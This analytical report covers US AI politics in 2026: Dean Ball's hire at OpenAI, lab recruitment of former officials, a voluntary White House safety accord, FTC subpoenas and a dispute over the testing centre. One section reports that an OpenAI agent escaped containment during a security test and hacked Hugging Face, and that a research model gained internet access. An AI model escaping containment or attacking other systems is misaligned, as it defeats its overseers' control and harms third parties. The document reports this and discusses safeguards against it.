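A hypothetical bank could save $2 million over the life of a project by running a Chinese model on its own servers instead of paying an American lab, and no law forbids this. Then a Treasury official says in a speech that banks should think carefully about Chinese AI, and a bank examiner asks for a list of every system that uses it. The bank's lawyers now see a 10 percent chance that it will have to replace the system and answer to regulators, at a cost of $30 million. The expected loss of $3 million exceeds the savings, so the bank buys the American product. Since officials have issued no rule, the bank has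 little to challenge in court. A small start-up that no financial regulator supervises would probably keep the Chinese model.

OpenAI would gain from this, since banks and hospitals are valuable customers and free Chinese models put pressure on its prices. Anthropic, Google and any other American developer would gain too.

Sacks, who still advised the White House from outside, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture. Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture nine months earlier.

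Ball had predicted what officials would do, not asked them to do it, though his wording gave Sacks some excuse for confusing the two. A reader could take "best strategy" as praise, and Ball now worked for a company that stood to profit. SmarterX later blurred the same distinction by reporting that Ball had "suggested" the policy. Ball's June essay makes it unlikely that he was recommending the policy, which would have subjected banks to the same uncertainty he had criticized three weeks earlier. In the essay, he complained at length that labs had to guess what the government wanted. He compared their position with that of the crypto industry under Biden, which came to prefer clear regulation to unpredictable use of state power.

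Over the weekend of July 18, Ball said he had not meant his post to recommend "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI". Soft law means official pressure without a binding rule. The word "ill-justified" leaves open whether he would support such pressure if officials had a good reason for it.

Ball had also pointed out that several agencies, including the Pentagon, already blocked their employees from using Chinese AI, and that regulated companies had taken this as a signal to avoid it too. Emil Michael replied on July 19 that this had happened through a "democratic process" and was "not some Deep State scheme". He then called Ball the "supreme village idiot" of AI and said Ball's IQ and Ball's own estimate of it were about 40 points apart.

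Michael was defending the agencies' right to make such decisions, while Ball was describing how those decisions affect companies. Both can be correct, because an elected government has the right to decide what its staff install on their computers, but a bank's lawyers may still read the decision as a warning.

The insults probably had more to do with Ball's months of attacks on the Anthropic designation, which was largely Michael's work, than with China. Axios noted that the Pentagon had made similarly personal attacks in the Anthropic dispute, and thought the new quarrel could bring OpenAI closer scrutiny. OpenAI had good reason to worry about Michael in particular, because it supplied models for the Pentagon's classified systems and the previous supplier he fell out with, Anthropic, had received the designation.

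### The New York Post's anonymous officials

In August the New York Post ran an exclusive headlined "OpenAI risks White House relationship with hiring of 'nuisance' AI policy executive". In the opening, reproduced in Ground News' *OpenAI Strategist Dean Ball Argues Frontier AI Labs Must Counterbalance State Power*, the Post described a "heated feud" and said White House officials were warning OpenAI about the hire.

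According to SmarterX's summary, three anonymous officials told the Post that Ball had exaggerated his part in the Action Plan, that he had been a junior-to-mid-level analyst, and that his colleagues had regularly ignored his ideas. One called him "at best a nuisance, and at worst irrelevant".

Hiring somebody irrelevant would be unlikely to endanger OpenAI's relationship with the White House, so the officials' complaint makes more sense if it was about Ball's standing in 2026. Journalists and readers gave his criticism extra weight because he had helped to write the president's AI strategy, and OpenAI had now given him a senior title. If he had been a minor figure, officials would naturally resent hearing him treated as an authority on their policy. They could also reasonably expect a company that wanted their trust to hire someone who criticised them more discreetly.

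Paul Roetzer, SmarterX's chief executive, guessed that the line about the administration's lack of frontier AI experience had angered people most. That is possible, but Ball had given officials several other reasons to dislike him.

Ball and the administration also disagreed about who should hold power over AI. Ball wrote in June that the future was likely to go badly if only a narrow group, including the federal government, could use the best AI. Other coverage from around the time of the Post's story, collected by Ground News, reported him arguing that frontier labs must counterbalance the power of the state. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic rested on the opposite principle, that elected leaders and not companies should decide how the government uses AI. An official who had just spent months defending that principle would see Ball's job as more than a communications problem.

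OpenAI answered that Ball's role was research, not lobbying, and pointed to a June 18 post by Kwon welcoming him. Ball responded to the story with jokes. OpenAI's description is accurate if lobbying means asking officials for things, which was the job of others at the company, including its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane. But Ball's own announcement said his team would draft proposals for legislation and think about the labs' relationship with the federal government. Lobbyists draw their arguments from such work, so "research" understates his role.

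No White House official seems to have given the warning on the record. The two critics who spoke openly were Sacks, an outside adviser, and Michael, a Pentagon official, so it is unclear whether the three anonymous officials spoke for the White House or only for themselves.

### Who wrote the AI Action Plan

The dispute over authorship is easier to judge, because people had been describing Ball's role for nearly a year before the Post's story. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours introduced him as "the main staff writer" of the plan. In spring 2026, Mounk called him "the primary staff drafter" in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, and Ball made the same claim when he announced his move to OpenAI. His think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, claimed only "co-authorship" for him in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). The Revolving Door Project called him the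 primary author, and Axios called him an "architect" of the plan.

These descriptions are not independent of each other, since podcast hosts usually take their introductions from the guest's own biography. The Revolving Door Project has no wish to flatter Ball, but its campaign against moves between government and industry is more persuasive if the people making them are important. The officials who disputed his role seem to have waited until he was in a public quarrel with the administration. Their accounts also carry less weight if they did not work with him in 2025, and Ball says most of the people now making AI decisions were not involved then.

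Ball arrived in April 2025, more than two months into the six that Trump had allowed for the plan and after the labs had sent in their proposals. He had time to write most of the text, but he did not choose its purpose, and his superiors had to approve what he wrote.

Ball's usual wording allows for this. A staff drafter writes a document that more senior people decide on, and in the June essay he referred only to "my contributions". He also conceded part of what the anonymous officials said later. He wrote that he wished he had countered the "deeply mistaken" advice about AI risk more forcefully while he was in government, and added, "Mea culpa." The officials' claim that colleagues had ignored his ideas therefore had some basis.

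Yet some of Ball's ideas probably survived. He says he wrote about the risks of frontier AI while working on the plan, and the published version warns about them.

Ball's rank says little about how much he contributed. "Senior policy adviser" sounds grander than "junior-to-mid-level analyst", but OSTP is a small office where a fairly junior person can write an important document. Ball most likely did the largest share of the drafting and had much less say over the policy. If so, the officials were right that he had not run AI policy, but had little basis for saying he exaggerated, at least if he claimed only to be a "drafter". Other people made most of the stronger claims about his role.

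### What happened next

The Post's story described only a warning. In *White House officials warn that OpenAI is risking its relationship*, a note for financial traders, Newsquawk reported "no formal action" and read the warning as a sign that the relationship was conditional. The government does not appear to have cancelled an OpenAI contract, restricted a model or opened a case because of Ball. OpenAI kept recruiting from Trump's administration, and by early November it had hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary (Carter, 2026, *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit*).

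Informal harm to OpenAI's relations with officials is harder to rule out, because an official who stops returning the company's calls leaves no record, and OpenAI would have little reason to publicise it.

Ball's hire made OpenAI's existing disagreement with the administration more visible. When the company launched GPT-5.6 to its short list of partners, ten days before Ball started work, it said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Ball made the same point less politely in his essay that day. OpenAI complied with the process, criticised it in general terms and blamed nobody, whereas Ball described officials as ignorant and, in some cases, complacent. Dismissing him would have made the company more tactful but left its policy much the same.

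However, tact can matter a great deal to this administration. Michael's memo on Anthropic had given the company's hostility in the press as one reason for calling it a threat. OpenAI had agreed in advance not to control what Ball published, so it could not promise officials that he would be quieter.

Roetzer doubted that the arrangement would last. He expected the administration to keep up the pressure, and Ball to leave if OpenAI asked him to tone down his writing. At the end of August, Furman University's *AI in America* still listed him as OpenAI's head of Strategic Futures for a talk in January 2027. No outlet seems to have reported his departure since then, but the August listing doesn't show whether he still held the job in December.

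## 2026: whom else the labs hired, and how Washington received them

Dean Ball's reception was unusual. The labs hired other well-connected people from both parties in 2026, but the administration said almost nothing about them in public. Anthropic put one former Trump aide on its board, used another as a consultant, and later gave its top government relations job to a veteran of Barack Obama's White House. OpenAI built up a policy staff with ties to both parties. Then, the day before the midterm elections, it announced it had hired Dan Driscoll, Trump's former Army secretary.

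| Date of news | Person | Earlier post | New role | Administration's reported response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 13 | Ann O'Leary | Chief of staff to California's Democratic governor | Vice president of global policy, OpenAI | None |
| February 13 | Chris Liddell | Deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House | Director, Anthropic | None |
| April | Harrison Fields | Deputy press secretary in Trump's second White House | Consultant, Anthropic | Would not comment on him |
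| August 4 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Special assistant in Obama's White House, later a judge | Chief global affairs officer, Anthropic | None |
| September 5 | Jessica Schumer | Chief of staff of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers | State policy in the Northeast, OpenAI | None |
| September 5 | Caulder Harvill-Childs | Worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House | State policy in the Southeast, OpenAI | None |
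| November 2 | Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | Senior counselor for national security modernization, OpenAI | None to the hire, but praise when he resigned |

Officials may have been unhappy even though they didn't comment publicly. Their complaints about Anthropic's Biden-era staff were also made in private, and became public only because people who knew about them talked to reporters.

### Anthropic and Trump's former aides

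Anthropic already had three veterans of Trump's first administration on an advisory council. Liddell's appointment to the board mattered more, because a company's directors oversee its chief executive. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026), he helped oversee technology, economic and regulatory policy as deputy chief of staff for policy coordination, after being a senior executive at Microsoft and General Motors. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, presented him as a good director rather than an envoy to the White House, saying the company wanted his judgement and his experience of technology and governance.

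Two weeks later, Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. The dispute was over contract terms, which Liddell's arrival did not change, and President Trump, whom Liddell had once served, joined in the attack. Liddell may have helped behind the scenes later, but published accounts of that summer's talks credit others, such as co-founder Tom Brown.

Fields had left the White House much more recently. From January to August 2025 he handled press strategy for several departments, including Justice, the Treasury and Energy. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job* reported, citing its sister newsletter PunchUp, that he had been a consultant to Anthropic since 2025. Fields replied that he was "not staff at Anthropic" and did not lobby for it, which did not rule out consulting. The company then confirmed that he worked with it. His new firm lists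 him as a lobbyist, but he could have been lobbying for other clients.

Anthropic dated its relationship with Fields to 2024, before he joined the White House. If that date is right, he must have either ended the relationship or continued it while he was there. Nothing in the article suggests that he continued it, and the year may be wrong.

Anthropic and the administration were on speaking terms again in April, when Anthropic had Mythos and the government wanted it. The Daily Beast thought the hiring of Fields might help to explain the improvement, but Mythos is a likelier explanation. By either account, Fields was already advising the company when Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. The White House official who would not discuss Fields did talk about working with AI companies to fix "critical software vulnerabilities", which also fits the government's interest in Mythos better.

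### Cuéllar's brief

In August, five weeks after the export controls on Fable ended, Anthropic created the post of chief global affairs officer for Cuéllar. He had sat on the California Supreme Court and, until July, led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In January he had joined Anthropic's four-member Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its public mission, and he gave up that seat to take the job.

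In *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, Dastin (2026) reported for Reuters that Cuéllar would manage relations with Washington and the many countries where Anthropic was expanding, and that the company wanted him to find common ground with Trump's administration. A spokesperson called him a consensus builder.

Cuéllar's background made him seem an odd choice for this. Officials had complained for more than a year that Anthropic hired Democrats and encouraged state regulation. He had worked for Obama, and a study he co-led in 2025 informed SB 53, California's disclosure law.

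Oren Cass, a prominent conservative who founded the think tank American Compass, vouched for Cuéllar. He told Reuters that Cuéllar would be "open-minded" about the administration's positions and eager to get to the root of any disagreement. Cass is a friend, and the two had organised lunch discussions for people from both parties, so he knew how Cuéllar argues but was hardly neutral. Dastin's article contains no reaction from the White House.

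Anthropic may have concluded that party affiliation mattered less than it had feared. Liddell's appointment had not visibly improved relations, but it had apparently helped to send Brown, a technical founder with almost no political background, to negotiate with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Cuéllar's job could also outlast this administration, and most of the governments he deals with are foreign.

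### OpenAI's policy staff

OpenAI hired Democrats too. O'Leary, who took charge of its global policy in January, had been chief of staff to Governor Gavin Newsom and a leading policy adviser to Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign against Trump, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). No outlet seems to have reported a White House complaint about the appointment. OpenAI was on good terms with the administration at the time, and six weeks later it agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. The contrast with Anthropic suggests that officials objected to a Democrat on the staff mainly when they already had a quarrel with the company.

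In the spring OpenAI recruited lobbyists and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) described the new approach as modelled on political campaigns.

OpenAI hired the September group to work on state politics. Besides Schumer and Harvill-Childs, the group included Thomas MacLellan, who had spent more than twenty years in cybersecurity and public policy and would handle state cyber defence. Curi (2026) first reported the hires in the Axios article *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* and noted that the company had picked people with ties to both parties.

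Schumer got most of the attention because her father, Chuck Schumer, leads the Democrats in the Senate. *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer's daughter amid regulatory talks*, a Washington Examiner story (Valora, 2026), placed the hire amid fights over AI rules on Capitol Hill. But her job covers the Northeastern states, and she previously ran Amazon's public policy work in New York, so she was an obvious candidate regardless of her family. OpenAI must still have known how the hire would look, and her family connections could help it get introductions.

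The group was supposed to work on what OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, calls "reverse federalism". He wants large states to pass similar AI laws, which would give companies something close to a national standard without waiting for Congress. Curi wrote that OpenAI had already influenced the transparency laws of California and New York.

OpenAI was therefore hiring people to shape the kind of law the administration wanted to get rid of. David Sacks had attacked Anthropic for something similar. OpenAI could reply that it still wanted Congress to override the states, and that until Congress acted, matching state laws were better than fifty different ones. Officials who cared about start-ups might not have found this reassuring, since a company that helps write the model law has an advantage over one that can't afford a state policy team, but they don't seem to have objected publicly.

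### The midterms and the 2028 election

The elections of November 3 gave every technology company a reason to seek out Democrats. In *Behind the Curtain*, an Axios column published two days earlier, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expected the party to win the House. A House majority can demand documents and call executives to testify, and Democrats were eager to investigate technology leaders who had been close to Trump. Meta was already strengthening its ties to Democrats.

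OpenAI's answer was a set of policies. Lehane and his staff had been preparing proposals since August, to publish right after the vote, when the outgoing Congress returned for its last weeks. They included:

- mandatory safeguards for the most powerful models, which Lehane called "speed limits";
- agreements with towns near data centres, and state laws giving residents a say in how companies build them;
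- help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and for people starting businesses;
- American leadership in setting international standards.

OpenAI also wanted people to call its data centres "AI compute campuses". The new name was the least substantial part of the plan, but it shows how unpopular data centres had become in both parties.

The first proposal would ask Congress for mandatory rules, which Trump's June order had avoided. It would have had little chance with a Republican Congress and a hostile president, but a Democratic House could at least pass a bill and force the Senate and the White House to take a position. Lehane said he was also thinking of the people preparing to run for president, and predicted that AI would be "*the* issue in 2028".

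Anthropic was planning for the same election more formally. In October it advertised for someone to "build and run Anthropic's presidential engagement program for the 2028 cycle" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*). The new employee would work out who might run in each party, offer the candidates and their advisers lessons in AI policy "on equal terms", prepare Anthropic's executives to meet them, and manage the company's political funding.

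Companies commonly talk to presidential campaigns through their lobbyists and donors. Bruce Freed, head of the non-partisan Center for Political Accountability, told Forlini that he had not seen a company do it so formally. He saw it as an AI company's attempt to shape or stave off regulation. Katie Harbath, who runs a technology policy consultancy, thought Anthropic was simply starting to build a relationship with whoever would be president in 2029.

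Freed's suspicion is reasonable, but Anthropic is much more likely to be trying to shape regulation than to "stave off" it, because the company keeps asking for more regulation than Trump wants. The job description covers the party platforms, the conventions and the transition, when a president-elect chooses staff in the weeks between the election and the inauguration. Someone who advises a campaign in 2028 may be running an agency a year later, with ideas about AI that came partly from Anthropic. Federal conflict-of-interest law doesn't restrict advisers before they take office.

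Anthropic can argue that candidates need to learn about AI from somebody, and that offering both parties the same lessons is fairer than helping one. Including both parties is also a sensible response to 2025, when a new administration already associated the company with the previous one. Fortune's story includes no response from the White House, and Anthropic did not immediately answer the magazine's questions.

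### Dan Driscoll at OpenAI

OpenAI hired Driscoll, a Trump appointee, the day before an election that Democrats were likely to win, which looks like bad timing. But he was an unusual Trump appointee, and he had fallen out with the official who runs OpenAI's most important military customer.

He is a former Army officer who studied law at Yale with JD Vance, now the vice president. As Army secretary, he oversaw nearly a million soldiers and more than 265,000 civilians. He promoted cheap battlefield drones, which earned him the nickname "drone guy", and wanted to cut several well-known weapons, including an older model of the Apache helicopter. Trump also used him as a negotiator in the Russia-Ukraine war. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, added that he pushed the military to buy commercial software instead of ordering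 its own.

Driscoll's relations with Hegseth broke down over personnel decisions. In February, Hegseth forced out Colonel David Butler, a senior adviser to Driscoll and former spokesman for General Mark Milley, an enemy of Trump's. Driscoll had reportedly resisted (Axios, *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll resigns from post*, 2026). In April, Hegseth removed the Army's top general, Randy George. Driscoll openly disagreed and said he "loved" George (Washington Examiner, *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll resigns after monthslong rift with Hegseth*).

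Driscoll resigned on August 31 without giving a public reason, PBS reported. Axios (2026) attributed the decision to the dismissal of the generals and to his feeling that somebody was blocking his reforms. Anonymous officials told Axios that Hegseth had been "suspicious and paranoid" about Driscoll, partly because Driscoll was close to Vance. "Paranoid" is the judgement of officials who plainly took Driscoll's side. Hegseth could say that a defence secretary is entitled to choose his generals, and that a subordinate who criticises those choices in public and has a friend in the vice president's office is a real problem.

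The White House was much warmer toward Driscoll. Its spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, said he had been "highly effective in advancing President Trump's agenda". An unnamed official said the White House had asked him to stay until after the midterms. Kelly had also praised him in the spring, at the height of the tension, in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Dan Driscoll has no intent to resign as Army secretary*.

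All of this praise was for Driscoll's work in the Army. Kelly's statement came two months before OpenAI hired him, so it can't count as approval of the new job, and neither the White House nor the Pentagon seems to have commented on the hire. Praise for a departing official is also routine. The request to stay is better evidence, since politeness didn't require it, but it may only mean that the White House didn't want to lose an Army secretary in the middle of a war and shortly before an election. And when Driscoll and Hegseth could no longer work together, Driscoll was the one who left.

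Driscoll still had a better reputation at the White House than in Hegseth's office. A lab that hires someone like Driscoll may gain favor with one part of the executive branch and lose it with another. Hegseth's department matters a good deal to OpenAI because it uses the company's models on classified networks. Emil Michael, who works for Hegseth, had already insulted Ball in public that summer.

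Driscoll's job keeps him at some distance from the Pentagon. OpenAI announced a new role in which he would advise on AI in national and cyber security, "with a particular focus on working with U.S. allies", and explain to its staff what security institutions need. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role*, connected the role with Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for protecting allies and partners from cyberattacks, which OpenAI had opened to Ukraine. Driscoll knows Ukrainian officials from the peace talks.

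Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg he thought OpenAI was continuing to hire important officials to improve its relationship with the government and sell more to federal agencies. The company already had a retired general, Paul Nakasone, on its board. Lee's explanation and OpenAI's are compatible, since allied armies often prefer equipment that works with the American military's.

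Driscoll's move could raise conflict-of-interest concerns, as Lee also pointed out. An Army secretary who favours commercial software helps companies like OpenAI, and two months after leaving the post Driscoll was working for one. That general policy doesn't trigger any restriction under Section 207. His post ranked below the cabinet, so he is probably "senior" but not "very senior" under the law. That would bar him from asking his old department for official action on OpenAI's behalf until about September 2027. If he was responsible for a particular contract with OpenAI in his last year, he must stay out of it for at least two years. If he was discussing a job with the company before he resigned, he should have stayed out of any decision that affected it.

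The law allows him to call Vance, but it is stricter about his work with foreign governments, which is supposed to be his main concern. He may help Ukraine protect its power stations, but for a year he may not advise Ukrainian officials on how to get a decision from the US government.

Several things make the timing look less strange. The midterms could change who controls Congress, but Trump's appointees would keep running the Pentagon and deciding on exports until January 2029. A company that sells to the government needs allies in both Congress and the executive branch, and OpenAI had already hired O'Leary and Schumer. Driscoll was also one of the Trump officials Democrats disliked least. Sixteen Democrats had backed his confirmation, and members of both parties were sorry to see him go. His friendship with Vance could become even more valuable if Vance runs for president in 2028.

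The date may simply reflect how long the hiring took. Driscoll became available in September, and two months is a normal time to agree on a senior job. The White House had asked him to stay until after the midterms, and if he had, nobody would have wondered about the date.

### Recruits from the intelligence agencies

OpenAI and Anthropic were also recruiting from US intelligence agencies to protect their models and research from foreign spies, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. OpenAI had reportedly hired from the CIA. The chief executive of Strider, an intelligence company, said that foreign states now target big technology firms "in the same way" as they target countries.

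Officials have more reason to welcome former intelligence officers than to welcome a well-connected lobbyist. The officers can help a lab prevent the kind of Chinese access to Mythos that the White House had suspected, or at least detect it before the government does.

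## September to December 2026: talks, investigations and turnover at the White House

In autumn 2026 the labs and the executive branch got on better in public than they had in June. Trump hosted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for lunch and signed a safety accord with him. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff who had helped repair relations with Anthropic, left the White House in November.

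By September, officials were also worried about what a frontier model might do on its own before its developer had released it to anyone. In June they had mostly feared what hackers and foreign governments might do with such a model.

### OpenAI's escaped agent

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, a model that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped containment during a security test. The agent set off a hack of Hugging Face, a start-up where developers store and share their work. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, received a briefing and was monitoring the incident, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

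Some members of Congress wanted more than monitoring. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that does something risky its developer didn't intend. Six House members from both parties proposed compulsory security audits of the most powerful models, by auditors that the Commerce Department would accredit. Shortly before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had suggested compulsory testing by the National Security Agency (NSA), and he said the incident showed why it was necessary.

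OpenAI then interrupted its own work three times:

- On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Axios reported this in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).
- On September 20 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the end of this pause to October 1.
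- On September 28 it halted the rollout of a new model, which The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026) identified as GPT-6.1 Astra.

These incidents exposed a gap in Trump's June order on testing. The order lets a lab give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. OpenAI's agent escaped during one of the company's own tests, so a federal examination shortly before release could easily have come too late. To prevent a repeat, officials would need to know how OpenAI isolates its models, who can stop a test, and whether managers listen to warnings.

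The last of these was in doubt. The New York Times reported on September 29 that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about its models' security months before the hack. Executives had pressed for faster testing, according to company emails described in Duball's article for the privacy association IAPP, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

In June, the government had wanted OpenAI to limit who received GPT-5.6. By autumn, it wanted evidence that OpenAI could control its models internally. The accord OpenAI signed in September included controls to stop models from hacking, and the FTC reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents. OpenAI said in November that it now trained frontier models without live internet access and could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also requires a written safety argument, and a review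 before a model moves from researchers to other staff and then to the public.

The White House was much gentler with OpenAI than it had been with Anthropic. In June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to deal with a jailbreak that exposed flaws other models could also find. When OpenAI's agent compromised another company's systems, the White House reportedly responded by monitoring the situation. OpenAI's better relations with the administration may have helped, but export controls would also have been a poor remedy, since they restrict who can use a model and the problem was how OpenAI had run a test.

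### The September 29 meeting

In September, Amodei called on the leading AI companies to slow development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also wanted to give safety measures time to catch up, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played down the danger. Trump had mostly dismissed such concerns as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) in the Washington Examiner.

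Competitors who agree to slow down also risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that the companies could discuss safety, though Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. On September 18 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's renamed AI company, SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

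Amodei met Trump alone on September 28, according to *AI Leaders Powwow With Trump at White House Lunch* (Barmann, 2026). Open Magazine's *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development* mentions a private dinner that Amodei declined to discuss, probably the same occasion. Three days before the meeting, an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation.

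The next day Trump hosted a lunch at the White House. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), an Associated Press story, lists the guests. Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson attended. Industry guests included Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, represented the company. Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left.

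At the talks, Amodei wanted a slower pace and independent checks on models. Trump had ruled out federal limits earlier that day, promising to "never stifle the growth" of the technology. He wanted help with data centres, which had become unpopular in both parties. He said afterwards that the executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs.

Trump, Amodei, Brockman, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk signed a voluntary accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Bezos and Nadella are not on the Associated Press's list of signers. The companies promised to:

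- run internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and give the responsible staff enough power to stop models from hacking;
- work with an independent external auditor, who would assess whether the controls were effective;
- set up a committee of the board of directors to examine the internal and external auditors' reports.

The accord's signers accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. There was no enforcement yet, but Trump called the accord "morally binding" and talked of appointing a committee of about ten people to oversee it. "They're really going to be policing each other," he said, as quoted by Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree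 to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

Like the voluntary commitments that labs made to Biden in 2023, the new accord has no penalties. Its one improvement is that a board that receives a written warning from an auditor can't easily claim later that it didn't know. But each company seems to choose its own auditor, and neither the Associated Press nor Duball mentions any duty to publish the findings. The public and rival labs may never learn that an auditor found a company's controls inadequate, so it is hard to see how the companies would police each other.

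The libertarian Cato Institute liked the accord more than most. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, said only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs would reduce the risks. Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start". Amodei, who had just signed it, told reporters that how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion".

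He had reason to say so, since published accounts of the accord mention neither a slowdown nor an antitrust waiver. Five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump could show voters that he had acted on AI safety without regulating anyone. The labs avoided compulsory rules, which suited Meta and Nvidia better than it suited Anthropic. Still, Amodei had dealt directly with the president and signed the accord, which would have been hard to imagine in February.

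External audits were also central to the plan that Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, had published in June. The resemblance is weak evidence that he influenced the White House, because he wanted the government to license the auditors, and OpenAI's June proposals and the July House bill also included audits.

### The FTC's investigation

After the lunch, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI. Duball noted that he left out the FTC. About two weeks later, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). The investigation had begun that summer, and the FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

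The FTC can act without a law on AI because it already has power over unfair and deceptive business practices. If a lab advertised that it checks every new model for hacking abilities before its staff may use it, then skipped the check to meet a deadline, the FTC could argue that the lab had misled customers about something that mattered to them. The FTC would have a harder case against a lab that had an accident but had never promised customers that such accidents couldn't happen.

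Later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could be expensive and force it to change how it designs its models. The demand came at a bad time for the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and had already warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots.

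The investigation covered OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and OpenAI's agent had given the FTC a good reason to ask about safety. A reader might still suspect that the demand was retaliation, given the administration's record with Anthropic and the FTC chairman's seat on Trump's Super Intelligence Force. But nothing public about the investigation resembles the Pentagon's March memo, which complained about Anthropic's dealings with the press.

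The investigation is in some tension with the administration's earlier AI Action Plan, which called for a review of the FTC's Biden-era investigations. Officials could answer that they had objected to excessive regulation, not to making companies keep their promises. Neither report mentions charges against either lab.

### Who the testing centre answers to

By November the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and still had no permanent director. On November 8 the Associated Press, citing anonymous sources, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carried the story, said the arrangement raised concerns about the centre's independence.

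The centre sits under a Senate-confirmed commerce secretary, so it never had a court's independence, but Congress can question him about a test. White House aides seldom testify, and an informal arrangement may leave few records, so outsiders would find it harder to learn whether anyone had asked for a different result.

The White House also bargains with the labs whose models the centre tests. The centre's favourable finding on Fable 5's safeguards helped Anthropic in June because the researchers had no obvious reason to please the company and some reason to please the commerce secretary, who had just imposed the export controls. Staff who also answered to the White House might hesitate to contradict the president's advisers. If they cleared a model, people could suspect that its developer had friends in the White House.

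There is a reasonable case for closer contact. Trump's June order assigned testing of frontier models to several agencies, and somebody has to bring their results together and get them to the people deciding on a release. But the White House could get the results from the commerce secretary without having the centre's staff report to it. OpenAI's June plan would have had the centre's director report to a cabinet member instead.

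The report makes the centre's findings less convincing to foreign governments and customers, though it doesn't establish that anyone changed a test. Labs may also be less willing to share secrets about unreleased models if they don't know who will see them.

### Chinese distillation

On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training one model on a better model's answers. A developer might send a million programming problems to Claude through thousands of accounts, keep the solutions that work, and train its own model on them. The new model gains some of Claude's skill without its developer having to repeat Anthropic's research.

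The labs and the administration share an interest in curbing distillation, because the labs lose customers to it and officials want America to stay ahead of China. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models to build competitors, but distillation is common and not illegal in itself. In July talks with the Americans, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

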